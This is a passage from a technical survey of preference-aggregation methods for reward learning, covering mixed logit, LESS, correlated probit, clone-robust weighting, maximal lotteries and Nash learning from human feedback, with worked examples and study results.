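In a **mixed logit** model, each type of person follows a logit model with its own rewards. Economists use this name for what Xu and colleagues call soft choice models. One example is the population of three annotator types behind a, b and c. Pham and Mai note that, with enough types, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model.

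Mixed logit can also describe cycles, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Nested logit and correlated probit can't, because in both models a majority always prefers the option with the higher reward or average value, and these values put the options in a single order. This makes mixed logit the best candidate for describing the disagreements that cause problems in pairwise comparisons. But it gives each type of person a separate reward, so the developer still has to choose a rule for combining them into one.

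In **elimination by aspects**, a model the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, a person picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains. Suppose the feature of being a dog has weight 1. "Cat" and "feline" share a feature of weight 0.9, and each also has its own feature of weight 0.1. "Dog" then wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 48%. If "cat" and "feline" shared nothing and each had a weight of 1, "dog" would win a third of the time. The number of parameters in the general model grows exponentially with the number of options, because any subset of options might share a feature.

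Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer's attribute rule also starts with features, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*. A person first picks one of the attributes of the available options, with probability proportional to its value. They then pick one of the options that have that attribute, with probability proportional to how strongly each option expresses it. If "cat" and "feline" have exactly the same attribute and it is as valuable as the dog's, the person picks "dog" with probability 1/2 and each of the other two with probability 1/4.

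The attribute rule also handles overlapping options, such as a response with two metaphors or the large airline in the earlier example. If the attributes are the two destinations, the rule gives that airline the correct shares of 3/4 against one small airline and 1/2 against both. Someone still has to list the attributes, and for text the list could include imagery, mood, length and anything else a reader might care about.

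### A similarity correction tested on robots

Bobu and colleagues adapted the attribute rule for robots that learn what people want by watching them move. The usual model for this, which roboticists call Boltzmann rationality, is the logit model applied to trajectories. It therefore has the same problem with similar routes around an obstacle as with buses of different colours.

Their model is called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It treats each trajectory's features as a single attribute, so that trajectories with identical features share one option's probability. It then replaces exact matches with a measure of similarity that falls smoothly with distance:

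P(x) ∝ exp(r(x)) / (total similarity of x to all the trajectories on offer, including itself)

A trajectory with two near-identical neighbours therefore has about a third of the weight it would have alone. A bandwidth setting determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Bobu and colleagues choose it automatically from how the trajectories are spread out.

An experiment tested LESS on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. Participants chose a route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a left route and a right route of equal length, plus a bad route through the obstacle that served as the attention check, and 47.5% went left. Another group had two additional good routes on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%.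 In the second group, 41% went left, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

The second group had only 37 people, so its result has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. If the three right-hand routes are treated as a nest, 41% corresponds to a λ of about 0.24, but the data are compatible with almost any value from 0 to 0.9. The study is good evidence that people don't treat similar routes as independent options, but weak evidence about how much correction is needed. The participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, so those routes weren't exact clones.

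In simulations comparing LESS and Boltzmann, the model that the simulated person followed inferred that person's preferences more accurately. The gain from LESS therefore depends on whether real people behave as it predicts. Boltzmann learns too much from a demonstration with few similar alternatives and too little from one with many, because each alternative adds to the denominator of the choice probability. For the same reason, it gives a river sentence too low a reward when that sentence is chosen from a list full of river sentences.

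Twelve people then showed a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, for example by keeping it away from a laptop. There are infinitely many possible trajectories, so the learner had to compare each demonstration with a random sample of them. Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with ten different samples to see how much the answer changed. With a single demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than Boltzmann when the samples contained up to 100 trajectories, and there was no difference at 300 or 1,000. When they combined all twelve demonstrations, Boltzmann was more consistent. They could measure only consistency because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

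LESS wouldn't help with pairs of responses either. If x and y are the only two options, x is as similar to y as y is to x, so both have the same total similarity. This total cancels, and the result is Bradley-Terry, even if x and y are nearly identical.

### What choices among three options reveal

If correlations matter only for longer lists, data from pairs may contain too little information to learn them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove this for the correlated probit model. For any three or more options, with any average values and correlations, infinitely many other combinations of averages and correlations predict exactly the same win rate for every pair.

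When all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50/50, whatever the correlations are. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", people split evenly on each pair, whether "feline" means "cat" or an animal unrelated to cats. But when they choose from all three words at once, "dog" gets about half the choices if "feline" means "cat" and only a third if it doesn't.

In this model, the option with the higher average value in a pair wins more than half of the comparisons between the two. If the model is correct, a learner can therefore find the order of the options from pairs alone, but not how far apart their average values are or which options resemble each other.

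Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that choices from lists of three are enough to determine everything the model can determine. The argument first recovers the probability of each full ranking of three options:

P(x first, y second, z third) = P(y beats z) − P(y is best of the three)

This works because whenever y beats z, either y is the best of the three or x is ahead of both.

A person's ranking of three options depends only on the differences between the options' values, so one can draw each person as a point on a plane. For each pair of options, a line marks where the two are equally good, and the three lines divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. Each pair's win rate determines how far the average person is from that pair's line, and the share of people in each wedge determines the angles between the lines. These distances and angles give the average values and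 correlations for the three options. One can then combine the results from overlapping triples until they cover every option.

The amount of data needed grows roughly as n²/ε², where n is the number of options and ε is the permitted error. No method can do much better, because every pair of options must appear together about 1/ε² times. The method that reaches this rate uses full rankings of three options.

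These guarantees are weakest for near-duplicate options. They assume that each of the six rankings of any three options has probability at least γ, and the data requirement contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴. If "cat" and "feline" have a correlation of 0.99, the two rankings that put "dog" between them have probabilities of only about 1.6% each. For exact clones those probabilities are zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. In practice, a learner may still notice that two options are almost always ranked next to each other, but the proof gives no useful estimate of how much data that would take.

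The first experiments used artificial data with known correlations. Each model predicted a simulated person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. When the options' average values were equal and the correlations were strong, a probit model trained on choices from three options was right 79% of the time. Logit and a probit model trained on pairs were both right 50% of the time. The probit model trained on pairs also found correlations in data that had none.

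On real data, the advantage over logit almost disappeared. The table shows typical accuracy for some of the datasets, where the task was again to predict which of two items a person would prefer.

| Dataset | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, ten kinds that everyone ranked | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix, films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |
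| MovieLens, films with at least 50,000 ratings | 59% | 55% | 59% |

Choices from three options clearly improved the probit model, but on most datasets it still only matched logit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that the options in these datasets differ greatly in overall popularity, so a model without correlations already predicts well.

The correlations made a bigger difference when the researchers used each model to design a menu of two kinds of sushi. The aim was to maximize the average value people would get from whichever of the two they preferred. The logit menu had fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the kinds with the highest average values. The menu from the probit model trained on three options had sea urchin and ordinary tuna, because people who dislike tuna often like sea urchin. It included the top choice of more people in the test data than the logit menu did. This would be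 a reason for a system that suggests several replies to offer two different answers instead of two versions of the most popular one.

But correlated options aren't necessarily duplicates. In the Netflix data, the first two *Lord of the Rings* films had a correlation of 0.66, and so did *American Beauty* and *Being John Malkovich*. The second pair appeals to similar people, but neither film is a copy of the other. To predict choices, a developer needs to know which options compete for the same people, and correlations can show this. But merging options because they are correlated would combine answers with different content.

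None of these experiments used responses from a language model. A reward model would have to compute correlations from the text, because most responses appear only once. In some of the film experiments, the models used embeddings of the films instead of learning each film separately. Accuracy was usually the same or a few points lower.

### When a worse copy helps the original

Suppose half of a group prefers a sentence about a river and the other half prefers one about a weaver, and somebody adds a copy of the river sentence with a spelling mistake. In any random utility model, each person picks the option that makes the strongest impression on them, and adding the copy doesn't change their impressions of the other two. Some people may now pick the copy, but nobody who would have picked the weaver sentence will switch to the original river sentence, so the original's share can't rise above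 50%. This is true of logit, nested logit, probit and mixed logit, however the impressions are correlated.

Studies of consumer choice have often found the opposite, called the attraction effect. Adding a slightly worse version of a product can increase the original's share, perhaps because people see that the original is clearly better than the copy and take that as a reason to choose it. Adding a misspelled copy of the river sentence might raise the original's share from 50% to 56%, with 42% choosing the weaver and 2% the copy. No random utility model can fit the shares both before and after the copy is added.

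LESS isn't a random utility model, but it shifts choices in the wrong direction. If the copy is very similar to the original and has a much lower reward, LESS halves the original's weight even though almost nobody chooses the copy. The original's share then falls from 50% to about 33%, and the weaver's rises to about 67%.

The attraction effect resembles the way Borda's rule helps b when a slightly worse b′ appears. But Borda's scoring reverses the ranking of a and b without anyone changing their mind about them, while the attraction effect changes people's own choices. Comparing two responses at a time mostly avoids the problem, because no third response is shown. With longer lists, a logit model fitted to the choices in the example would put the river sentence ln(56/42), or about 0.29, above the weaver, even though people are evenly divided when they see only those two.

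## Weighting options by how much they differ from the rest

Nested logit changes how the learner models people's choices, which makes little difference when people compare only two responses at a time. Procaccia and colleagues instead keep the Bradley-Terry model and change how much each comparison counts. They give less weight to options with close neighbours than to options unlike any other. This works for pairwise comparisons, but the developer has to decide how to measure the distance between two options.

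### What robustness to near-copies requires

Procaccia and colleagues call a learner robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an option x′ within ε of an existing option x leaves the rewards of x and x′ at most δ apart and changes every existing reward by at most δ. Here ε can depend on the existing options as well as on δ. Halpern and colleagues state a stricter version in which, for each δ, the same ε must work for every list of options.

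The definition assumes that the data give the true win rate for every pair of options. With less data, adding a copy also adds new comparisons, so the rewards may reasonably change.

This requirement protects every reward, so it is stronger than Tideman's independence of clones, which protects only the winner. Protecting the winner is enough for an election but not for tuning a policy, where an option in third place still gets some probability. But robustness covers fewer kinds of copies. Approximate clones must be close together in the response space, and the theory assumes that every annotator then values them almost equally, whereas clones in the voting sense needn't be equally good.

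Removing exact duplicates before training doesn't make the standard learner robust. In the earlier example with options a, b and c, adding an exact copy of c changes the gap between the rewards of a and b by 0.22, so at least one of those rewards changes by at least 0.11. If the copy differs from c by a comma, a filter for exact duplicates leaves it in, and the rewards change by almost as much as they would with an exact copy. This happens however small the difference is, so no ε is small enough for δ = 0.1.

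Merging all options within a fixed distance of each other also fails. Suppose a developer merges two river sentences that beat the weaver sentence 60% and 50% of the time, and gives the merged option their average win rate of 55%. Adding a near-copy of the better sentence raises the average to about 57%, no matter how close the copy is.

### How the weights enter the loss

The method treats each option as a point in a response space, which is a region of embedding space that should contain every response the developer considers possible. It has three steps:

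1. Give each option y a weight w(y), equal to the share of the response space that is closer to y than to any other option on the list. Options that tie for a region split it equally, so the weights add up to 1.
2. Weight the comparison between x and y by the product w(x) · w(y).
3. Choose the rewards that minimise the weighted loss

−Σ w(x) · w(y) · P(x over y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · r(x)²

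The first sum runs over all ordered pairs, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards.

If we pick two random points in the response space and replace each with the nearest option on the list, the probability of getting x first and y second is w(x) · w(y). Multiplying the weights therefore makes the loss approximate the one from comparing responses spread evenly over the whole space. If the listed options are already spread evenly, they all have the same weight, and the method gives the same rewards as the standard one.

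The weights also replace D, the distribution from which the developer draws options for comparison, in the Borda score. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss ranks each option x by

Σ w(y) · P(x over y)

Weighting the penalty also matters because the standard penalty makes the rewards average zero over all the options, so adding a copy of a good option lowers every reward. The weighted penalty instead makes the weighted average zero, so adding a copy doesn't change the rewards if the copy and the original split the original's weight.

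### Three corners of a square

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1 and options at three of its corners. The option at (1, 0) gets the quarter of the square around its own corner. The options at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each get the quarter around their own corner and also share the quarter around the empty corner. They then add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), and the table also includes two closer copies.

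| Position of the copy | Weight of (0, 0) | Weight of (1, 0) | Weight of (1, 1) | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 | – |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.025 | 0.395 |
| (0.99, 1) | 0.371 | 0.249 | 0.0025 | 0.377 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

At (0.9, 1), the original and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, up from 0.375. As the copy moves closer to the original, this total returns to 0.375 and the weights of the other two options return to their old values.

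The original and the copy share their weight very unevenly unless they are in exactly the same place. The copy at (0.9, 1) gets 94% of their combined weight because it lies between the original and most of the square. The uneven split hardly affects the rewards if annotators value the two almost equally, because a third option then does about equally well against either.

Suppose options a, b and c each represent a third of the response space, and an exact copy of c takes half of c's third. The table shows each option's Borda score with equal weights and with weights based on how much each option differs from the rest.

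| List | Weights | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/3 each | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| a, b, c and a copy of c | 1/4 each | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| a, b, c and a copy of c | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

With the new weights, a stays ahead of b, and the fitted gap between them is still about 0.12.

Whether an inexact copy preserves the order of the other options depends on how close it is to the original. Suppose a is at (0, 0), b at (1, 0) and c at (1, 1) in the square, and annotators value the copy exactly as they value c. Without the copy, a leads b by 0.516 to 0.500. With a copy 0.1 away from c, at (0.9, 1), a leads by only 0.513 to 0.511. A copy 0.2 away, at (0.8, 1), takes enough space from a and b to put b ahead, by 0.520 to 0.510.

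### Why close copies hardly change the rewards

The proof turns the old list into the new one in three steps, and shows that the rewards barely move at any of them:

1. Give x the combined weight that x and x′ will have on the new list, and give every other option its new weight. No weight changes by more than a multiple of ε.
2. Split x into two options with identical win rates, and divide its weight between them. This doesn't change any reward.
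3. Replace the win rates that x′ borrowed from x with its true ones. The two options are at most ε apart, so no win rate changes by more than a multiple of ε.

Procaccia and colleagues conclude that the rewards change by at most a multiple of √ε. To keep the change below δ, ε must then shrink in proportion to δ².

The published argument for the last step has a gap. It relies on how sharply the loss rises as the rewards move away from their best values, which depends on the smallest weight on the list. But the weight of x can shrink to zero as the copy approaches x. This happens to the weight of (1, 1) in the square.

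The theorem is still true, and one can prove it from the equation that the fitted rewards satisfy:

λ · r(x) + Σ w(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ w(y) · P(x over y)

Consider the option whose reward rises most in one of the steps. Its reward rises relative to every other option's, so none of its predicted win rates falls. The first term, λ · r(x), can therefore rise only as far as the changes in the weights and the true win rates allow. The same reasoning applies to the option whose reward falls most. Over all three steps, no reward can change by more than

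(total change in the weights + largest change in a win rate) / λ

This bound is proportional to ε, so it also improves on √ε, but it becomes weaker as the penalty λ gets smaller. With the copy at (0.99, 1), the weights change by a total of about 0.01. The bound then limits the effect of this change on any reward to 0.1 if λ is 0.1, and to 1 if λ is 0.01.

The theorem assumes that the response space has a finite volume and that the learner can set each option's reward separately. It also assumes that each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, with rewards that change by at most K per unit of distance. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem under the weaker assumption that win rates change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. Under either assumption, the guarantee is of little use if annotators react strongly to tiny changes in the text, such as a spelling mistake that almost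 everyone notices.

### The weighted loss in the Paris study

In the experiment with descriptions of Paris, adding "restaurants" as a fourth topic made the standard reward model rank art above romance. With the weighted loss, romance still ranked first, and the average reward of each topic was roughly the same in both datasets.

To calculate the weights, Procaccia and colleagues converted each description into an embedding and used principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along its main directions of variation, to get 1,500 coordinates. They then drew 100,000 random points from the response space and counted how many were nearest to each description. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons and therefore about 2,000 descriptions, so each description was nearest to about 50 points on average.

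They tried two response spaces. The first was the unit cube, which they acknowledge may contain many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers. The second included only points whose coordinates were all within a factor of two of the corresponding coordinates of an actual description. Romance came first in both datasets with either space.

The result didn't depend on the choice between these two spaces, which is encouraging, but the cube is an odd space to use for text. In 1,500 dimensions, a random point in the unit cube is typically about 22 units from the origin. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so all the descriptions are within 2 units of each other, in a small cluster far from a typical random point. Which description is nearest probably depends as much on the point's direction as on how crowded each description's surroundings are.

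A more direct test would check whether food and restaurants together got about a third of the weight in the second dataset, as food presumably should have in the first. The study reports the rewards but not the weights.

Very unequal weights would also make the results noisier. If a tenth of the comparisons carried nine tenths of the total weight, 1,000 comparisons would give results only about as precise as 120 equally weighted ones. The stable ranking is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show that the weights were a good measure of duplication.

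### What the weights depend on

Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the chosen embedding, distance measure and response space. The developer no longer has to find every duplicate but still has to decide which differences between responses matter. If the embedding places "safe" and "not safe" close together, the method will treat them as near-copies.

That choice can even decide which option wins. If we extend the square with a, b and c at three corners to the right until it is twice as wide, the new half contains no options, but all of it is closer to b or c than to a. The weights of a, b and c change from 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 to 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.4375, and b overtakes a by 0.535 to 0.531, even though the options and everyone's preferences are the same as before.

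An unusual response can also get too much weight. Suppose the response space is a line from 0 to 1, with five sensible answers at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and a garbled one at 1. The garbled answer gets 30% of the weight, and the sensible answer at 0.4 gets 35%. Almost everyone prefers any sensible answer to the garbled one, so comparisons with it do little to rank the sensible answers. Their order then depends mainly on how each compares with the answer at 0.4, which has half the remaining weight.

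This makes manipulation possible. In the published version of their paper, Procaccia and colleagues name adversarial manipulation as one way that datasets become unbalanced. The weights protect against somebody who floods the data with near-copies, but not against somebody who adds a few responses far from the others. The definition of robustness allows this because it covers only new options that are close to existing ones.

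The theory also needs many comparisons of every pair, while most responses in real data appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first and treating each group as one option, which would give each option more comparisons. The weights could then correct for any groups that are still near-copies. But the developer would again have to decide which responses belong together, which the weights were meant to make less necessary.

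Real datasets contain many prompts, and annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar results in that case, but their theorem doesn't cover it. They also say other weighting schemes could achieve the same goal.

### Weights from overlapping balls

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose a different scheme, developed for benchmarks that combine an AI model's scores on many tasks. If several tasks are nearly the same, a simple average favours models that are good at those tasks. The tasks correspond to voters rather than options, but the problem of dividing weight among near-copies is the same.

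The method draws a ball of radius r around each item. Each point inside at least one ball counts as one vote, split equally among all the items within r of it. An item's weight is its share of all the votes. An isolated item gets all the votes in its ball, while two near-copies have almost the same ball and each get about half of its votes.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that these weights have five properties when distance is measured in the ordinary, straight-line way:

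- Every item gets some weight.
- Items get equal weight if swapping them, perhaps along with others, leaves all the distances unchanged.
- Two items that are close together get almost equal weight.
- Moving the items slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy has almost no effect on the weights of items at least 2r away.

They also criticise the nearest-point weights of Procaccia and colleagues because the weights depend on an arbitrary response space, differ greatly between near-copies, and change abruptly when an approximate copy becomes exact.

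The ball method meets several of these objections. The developer chooses a radius instead of a response space, so adding an empty region doesn't change the weights. An isolated item also gets no weight for the empty space beyond its ball. On the line with five sensible answers and a garbled one, balls with a radius of 0.04 don't overlap, so each of the six answers gets a sixth of the weight, and the garbled one's share falls from 30% to 17%.

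Giving near-copies nearly equal weights would also help when data are scarce. In the square, the original at (1, 1) had a weight of only 0.025 after the copy was added, so the comparisons that annotators had already made with it would barely affect the learned reward.

However, the ball method does not always make the weights of near-copies add up to the weight of the original, which reward learning needs. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this property conflicts with two of their other requirements, that interchangeable items get equal weight and that close items get almost equal weight.

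The conflict appears with one weaver sentence and three river sentences that are all very close together, two of them much closer to each other than to the third. If each pair of copies shares the weight of one option, the weaver sentence gets 1/2, the third river sentence gets 1/4, and the closest two get 1/8 each. But all three river sentences are near-copies, so their weights should be almost equal.

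Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep the equal treatment and let the total vary. For example, if two options on a line are one radius apart, each has half the weight. Adding a copy of the first raises the combined weight of the original and its copy to 56%, however close together they are. The first step of the proof by Procaccia and colleagues requires this total to approach the original's old weight as the copy gets closer. With ball weights, the total can stay well above the old weight, so a reward learner that used them would not meet the definition of robustness. The effect on the rewards should be small if options within two radii of each other have similar win rates, which favors a small radius.

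In high dimensions, though, the method can fail to discount copies if the radius is small. With the 1,500 coordinates of the Paris study, two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share only about 5% of their volume, so two such options would each keep nearly all their weight. The radius has to be many times larger than the distance between copies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also allow a mixture of radii, which avoids relying on a single one.

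Calculating the weights also takes a lot of computation. The number of regions the balls create can grow exponentially with the number of items, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights from random points. The number of points needed doesn't depend on the dimension of the space, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of items. For 100 items, they need about 400 million points per item to guarantee with 95% confidence that every error is below 0.01. An error of 0.01 would be as large as the average weight. The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer points may be enough in practice.

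The ball method doesn't address the other objections. Berriaud and Wattenhofer take the distance between items as given, so the developer still has to choose an embedding. Responses that appear in only one comparison also still provide very little data.

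## Aggregation rules that ignore exact duplicates

Weighting options by how much they differ requires a good measure of distance, but handling exact duplicates does not. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method keep clones from changing which group wins, but they return a winner rather than the probability a language model needs for every response. Maximal lotteries supply these probabilities using only the win rates from pairwise comparisons.

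### A game between two lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over options. To compare two lotteries p and q, draw one option from each and ask an annotator to choose between them. The margin of x over y is

M(x, y) = P(x over y) − P(y over x)

which is zero when x and y tie. A lottery p is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. It is enough to check this against single options, because the margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against its parts:

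Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y, with the sum running over every x

This is a zero-sum game in which two players each pick an option and the loser pays the winner the margin. Halpern and colleagues note that von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees at least one maximal lottery, and linear programming can find one. If one option beats every other by a majority, the only maximal lottery always selects that option.

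In the earlier example with options a, b and c, no option beats both of the others. The margins are 0.28 for a over b, 0.28 for b over c and 0.10 for c over a. A maximal lottery has to tie with each option:

- Against a: 0.10 · p(c) = 0.28 · p(b)
- Against b: 0.28 · p(a) = 0.28 · p(c)
- Against c: 0.28 · p(b) = 0.10 · p(a)

Each option's probability is therefore proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives about 42% for a, 15% for b and 42% for c. This order differs from that of the Borda scores, where b came second and c last. The lottery includes b only because b beats c, and a small probability on b is enough to offset c's win over a because that win is narrow.

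### Why an exact copy changes nothing

Adding an exact copy of c, called c′, repeats c's row and column in the table of margins, with zeros in the entries that compare c with c′.

Adding the probabilities of c and c′ together turns any lottery over the four options into a lottery over the original three. The two lotteries have the same average margin against each of a, b and c, because c and c′ do equally well against each of them. The average margin against c′ equals the one against c, so c′ adds no new condition for being maximal. The four-option lottery is therefore maximal exactly when the merged one is.

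So a stays at 42% and b at 15%, while c and c′ share the other 42% in any proportion. The same argument works for any number of options and copies. With the standard fitted reward, however, adding a single copy of c put b ahead of a.

The other options' probabilities also don't need to change when the copy is worse than the original. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* for any copy that does no better than the original against any option on the list, because moving the copy's probability to the original can't hurt the lottery. The result covers a misspelled version of a river sentence, and the example where 60% of people preferred a to b and a slightly worse b′ helped b overtake a. The maximal lottery there gives 100% to a with or without b′.

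### A distribution instead of a reward

A maximal lottery provides this guarantee, but it gives the developer a probability distribution instead of a reward. A reward model can score a new response, filter training data or pick the best of 20 samples. The lottery gives probabilities only for the options on its list, and these don't measure quality. For example, b gets 15% and a gets 42%, although the lottery as a whole ties with both.

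An option's average margin against the lottery can serve as its score. This score also ignores exact copies, but it is zero for every option with a positive probability in the lottery. Using it as the reward for a, b and c would therefore leave the base model's probabilities unchanged.

The method also needs a win rate for every pair of options. Real data rarely provide this, so a neural network has to predict each win rate from the two texts.

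### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same game to whole policies. One policy beats another if annotators choose its responses more than half the time, and training looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery for a fixed prompt with a finite list of responses and no KL penalty. They show that this still holds if annotators who are indifferent between two responses choose at random.

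Developers can't list every response, so they approximate the solution by self-play. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' version, the current policy generates several responses, and each one's reward is the average rate at which it beats the others. This is a Borda score against opponents sampled from the policy. If the policy divides the river answer's probability among ten wordings, river answers come up as opponents no more often than before, so the extra wordings don't distort the score.

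In the earlier example, most voters prefer blue to red, but ordinary RLHF switches from blue to red once green is added. A two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, trained on this example with self-play, learned to answer blue almost every time, with or without green in the data. When three equal groups of voters had preferences that formed a cycle, the self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on a single colour.

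The learner looked up the win rates among three colours directly from the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network that predicts win rates would treat unfamiliar paraphrases alike.

Nash learning also has an advantage in average reward. Suppose annotators' rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their choices follow Bradley-Terry models, with a large number η measuring how sharply choices respond to rewards. Halpern and colleagues report that the best policy's average reward is at most about η/2 times that of the maximal lottery. No method does better in the worst case with one comparison per annotator. For the standard reward without a KL penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

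### What a KL penalty does to the guarantee

Maura-Rivero and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, but developers normally use one. In the version that Halpern and colleagues describe, each policy pays for its own divergence from the base model, and the game has exactly one equilibrium. Given its opponent, each player then faces the ordinary tuning problem, with a win rate in place of the reward. The equilibrium therefore satisfies

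π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · P(y over π))

where P(y over π) is the rate at which y beats a response drawn from π, and 1/β is the weight on the penalty.

An exact copy of c has the same win rate as c, so if the two divide c's old base probability between them, their weights add up to c's old weight. The old totals still satisfy the equation, and since there is only one equilibrium, they stay the same. But if the copy adds base probability, the totals change. The table compares a base model that gives a, b and c a third each with one that gives c and its copy a quarter each, or half in total.

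| β | c has 1/3 of base probability | c and its copy have 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | a 44%, b 28%, c 29% | a 31%, b 29%, c 40% |
| 100 | a 45%, b 16%, c 39% | a 43%, b 17%, c 40% |
| No penalty | a 42%, b 15%, c 42% | a 42%, b 15%, c 42% |

(Here β multiplies a win rate and not a Bradley-Terry reward, so its values aren't comparable with earlier ones.)

When Nash learning includes a penalty, the equilibrium depends on the total probability the base model gives an answer, but not on the number of wordings in itself. The same was true of ordinary RLHF when the base model supplied the comparisons, except that the base model also affected the fitted reward. In Nash learning, it affects the equilibrium only through the penalty.

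### Near-copies can still change the lottery

Halpern and colleagues point out that an approximate clone can change a maximal lottery no matter how close it is to the original. Suppose a river sentence and a weaver sentence tie, so every lottery over the two is maximal, including an even split. If we then add a second river sentence that ties with the first but beats the weaver sentence 50.1% of the time, any lottery that gives the weaver sentence some probability loses to the new sentence. The weaver sentence's share must therefore be zero, and this would be true even if the new sentence beat it only 50.0001% of the time.

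This example depends on the tie in the original list. If that list has only one maximal lottery, adding a sufficiently close copy changes the totals only slightly. As the copy approaches the option it resembles, the lottery must approach one that is maximal for the list with an exact copy, and all such lotteries have the same totals.

For instance, suppose c′ ties with c, but does one percentage point better than c against a and one point worse against b. The maximal lottery is then 43% for a, 17% for b and 40% for c′. The totals have moved by about two points, but c now gets nothing. A tiny difference between two wordings of the same answer can therefore decide which one the policy uses, even when it barely changes how often the policy gives that answer.

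How close a copy must be for a maximal lottery to ignore it depends on the margins. If the river sentence beats the weaver sentence 50.1% of the time, the lottery always picks the river sentence. If we add a second weaver sentence that ties with the first and beats the river sentence 50.1% of the time, the lottery never picks the river sentence. No single distance is small enough to prevent such changes for every list of options, so maximal lotteries fail the stricter definition of robustness to approximate clones. With the weighted likelihood of Procaccia and colleagues, a small change in a win rate changes the rewards only slightly.

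### Near-clones in rankings

Voting rules have the same difficulty with candidates who are almost clones. Delemazure measures how close two candidates are by the share of voters who rank someone between them and by the average number of candidates between them. The two measures can disagree. For example, nine of ten voters might rank x and y next to each other, while the tenth ranks x first and y last among 100 candidates. Then only 10% of voters separate x and y, but an average of 9.8 candidates lie between them.

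Tideman's condition is too strict for near-clones. Delemazure shows that every rule that follows the majority in two-candidate elections sometimes violates it, even if only one voter in a very large electorate ranks another candidate between the two near-clones. He therefore also considers a weaker condition, under which at least one of the two can withdraw without changing whether either of them wins or which other candidate wins.

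With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all fail even this test, however close the pair is. One of Delemazure's examples, with 2,026 voters, has these margins:

| Result | Margin in votes |
|---|---|
| a over b | 2,006 |
| b over c | 12 |
| c over a | 8 |
| a over d | 4 |
| d over b | 2 |
| c against d | 0 |

Only 13 voters rank anyone between a and b. Ranked pairs locks in a over b and b over c, skips c over a because it would create a cycle, and elects a. If b withdraws, c wins, and if a withdraws instead, d wins. So neither a nor b can win unless both stand. Schulze's method gives the same results.

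Delemazure leaves randomised rules to future work, but the maximal lottery does no better on this example. With all four candidates, it elects c with 99% probability. If a withdraws, c's probability falls to at most 14% and d gets the rest. Apart from a's win over b, every margin is at most 0.6% of the electorate, so near-ties again make such a large shift possible.

The result is better with three candidates. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method pass the weaker test for any pair, however many voters separate the two, whenever the method produces a single winner. The only difficult case is a majority cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, where a and b are the near-clones. If c wins, b can withdraw and c still wins, because c beats a. If a or b wins, a can withdraw and b wins, because b beats c. Instant runoff passes if it produces a single winner and at most a third of voters separate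 the pair.

Delemazure then looked at three collections of real rankings:

- **Scottish local elections.** None of the 1,070 elections had perfect clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. On average, 24% of voters separated the closest pair. Almost all the pairs that at most 20% of voters separated came from the same party.
- **Deliberation juries.** In 2,581 groups, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise their views. Perfect clones appeared in 36.5% of the groups, compared with 17.3% for random rankings.
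- **Figure skating.** Panels of seven to nine judges ranked between 14 and 30 skaters. Perfect clones appeared in 22 of 48 competitions.

The next table shows how often the rules passed the strict test on pairs that at least one but no more than 20% of voters separated.

| Rankings | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish elections | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
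| Deliberation juries | 85% | 83% | 71% | 73% |
| Figure skating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

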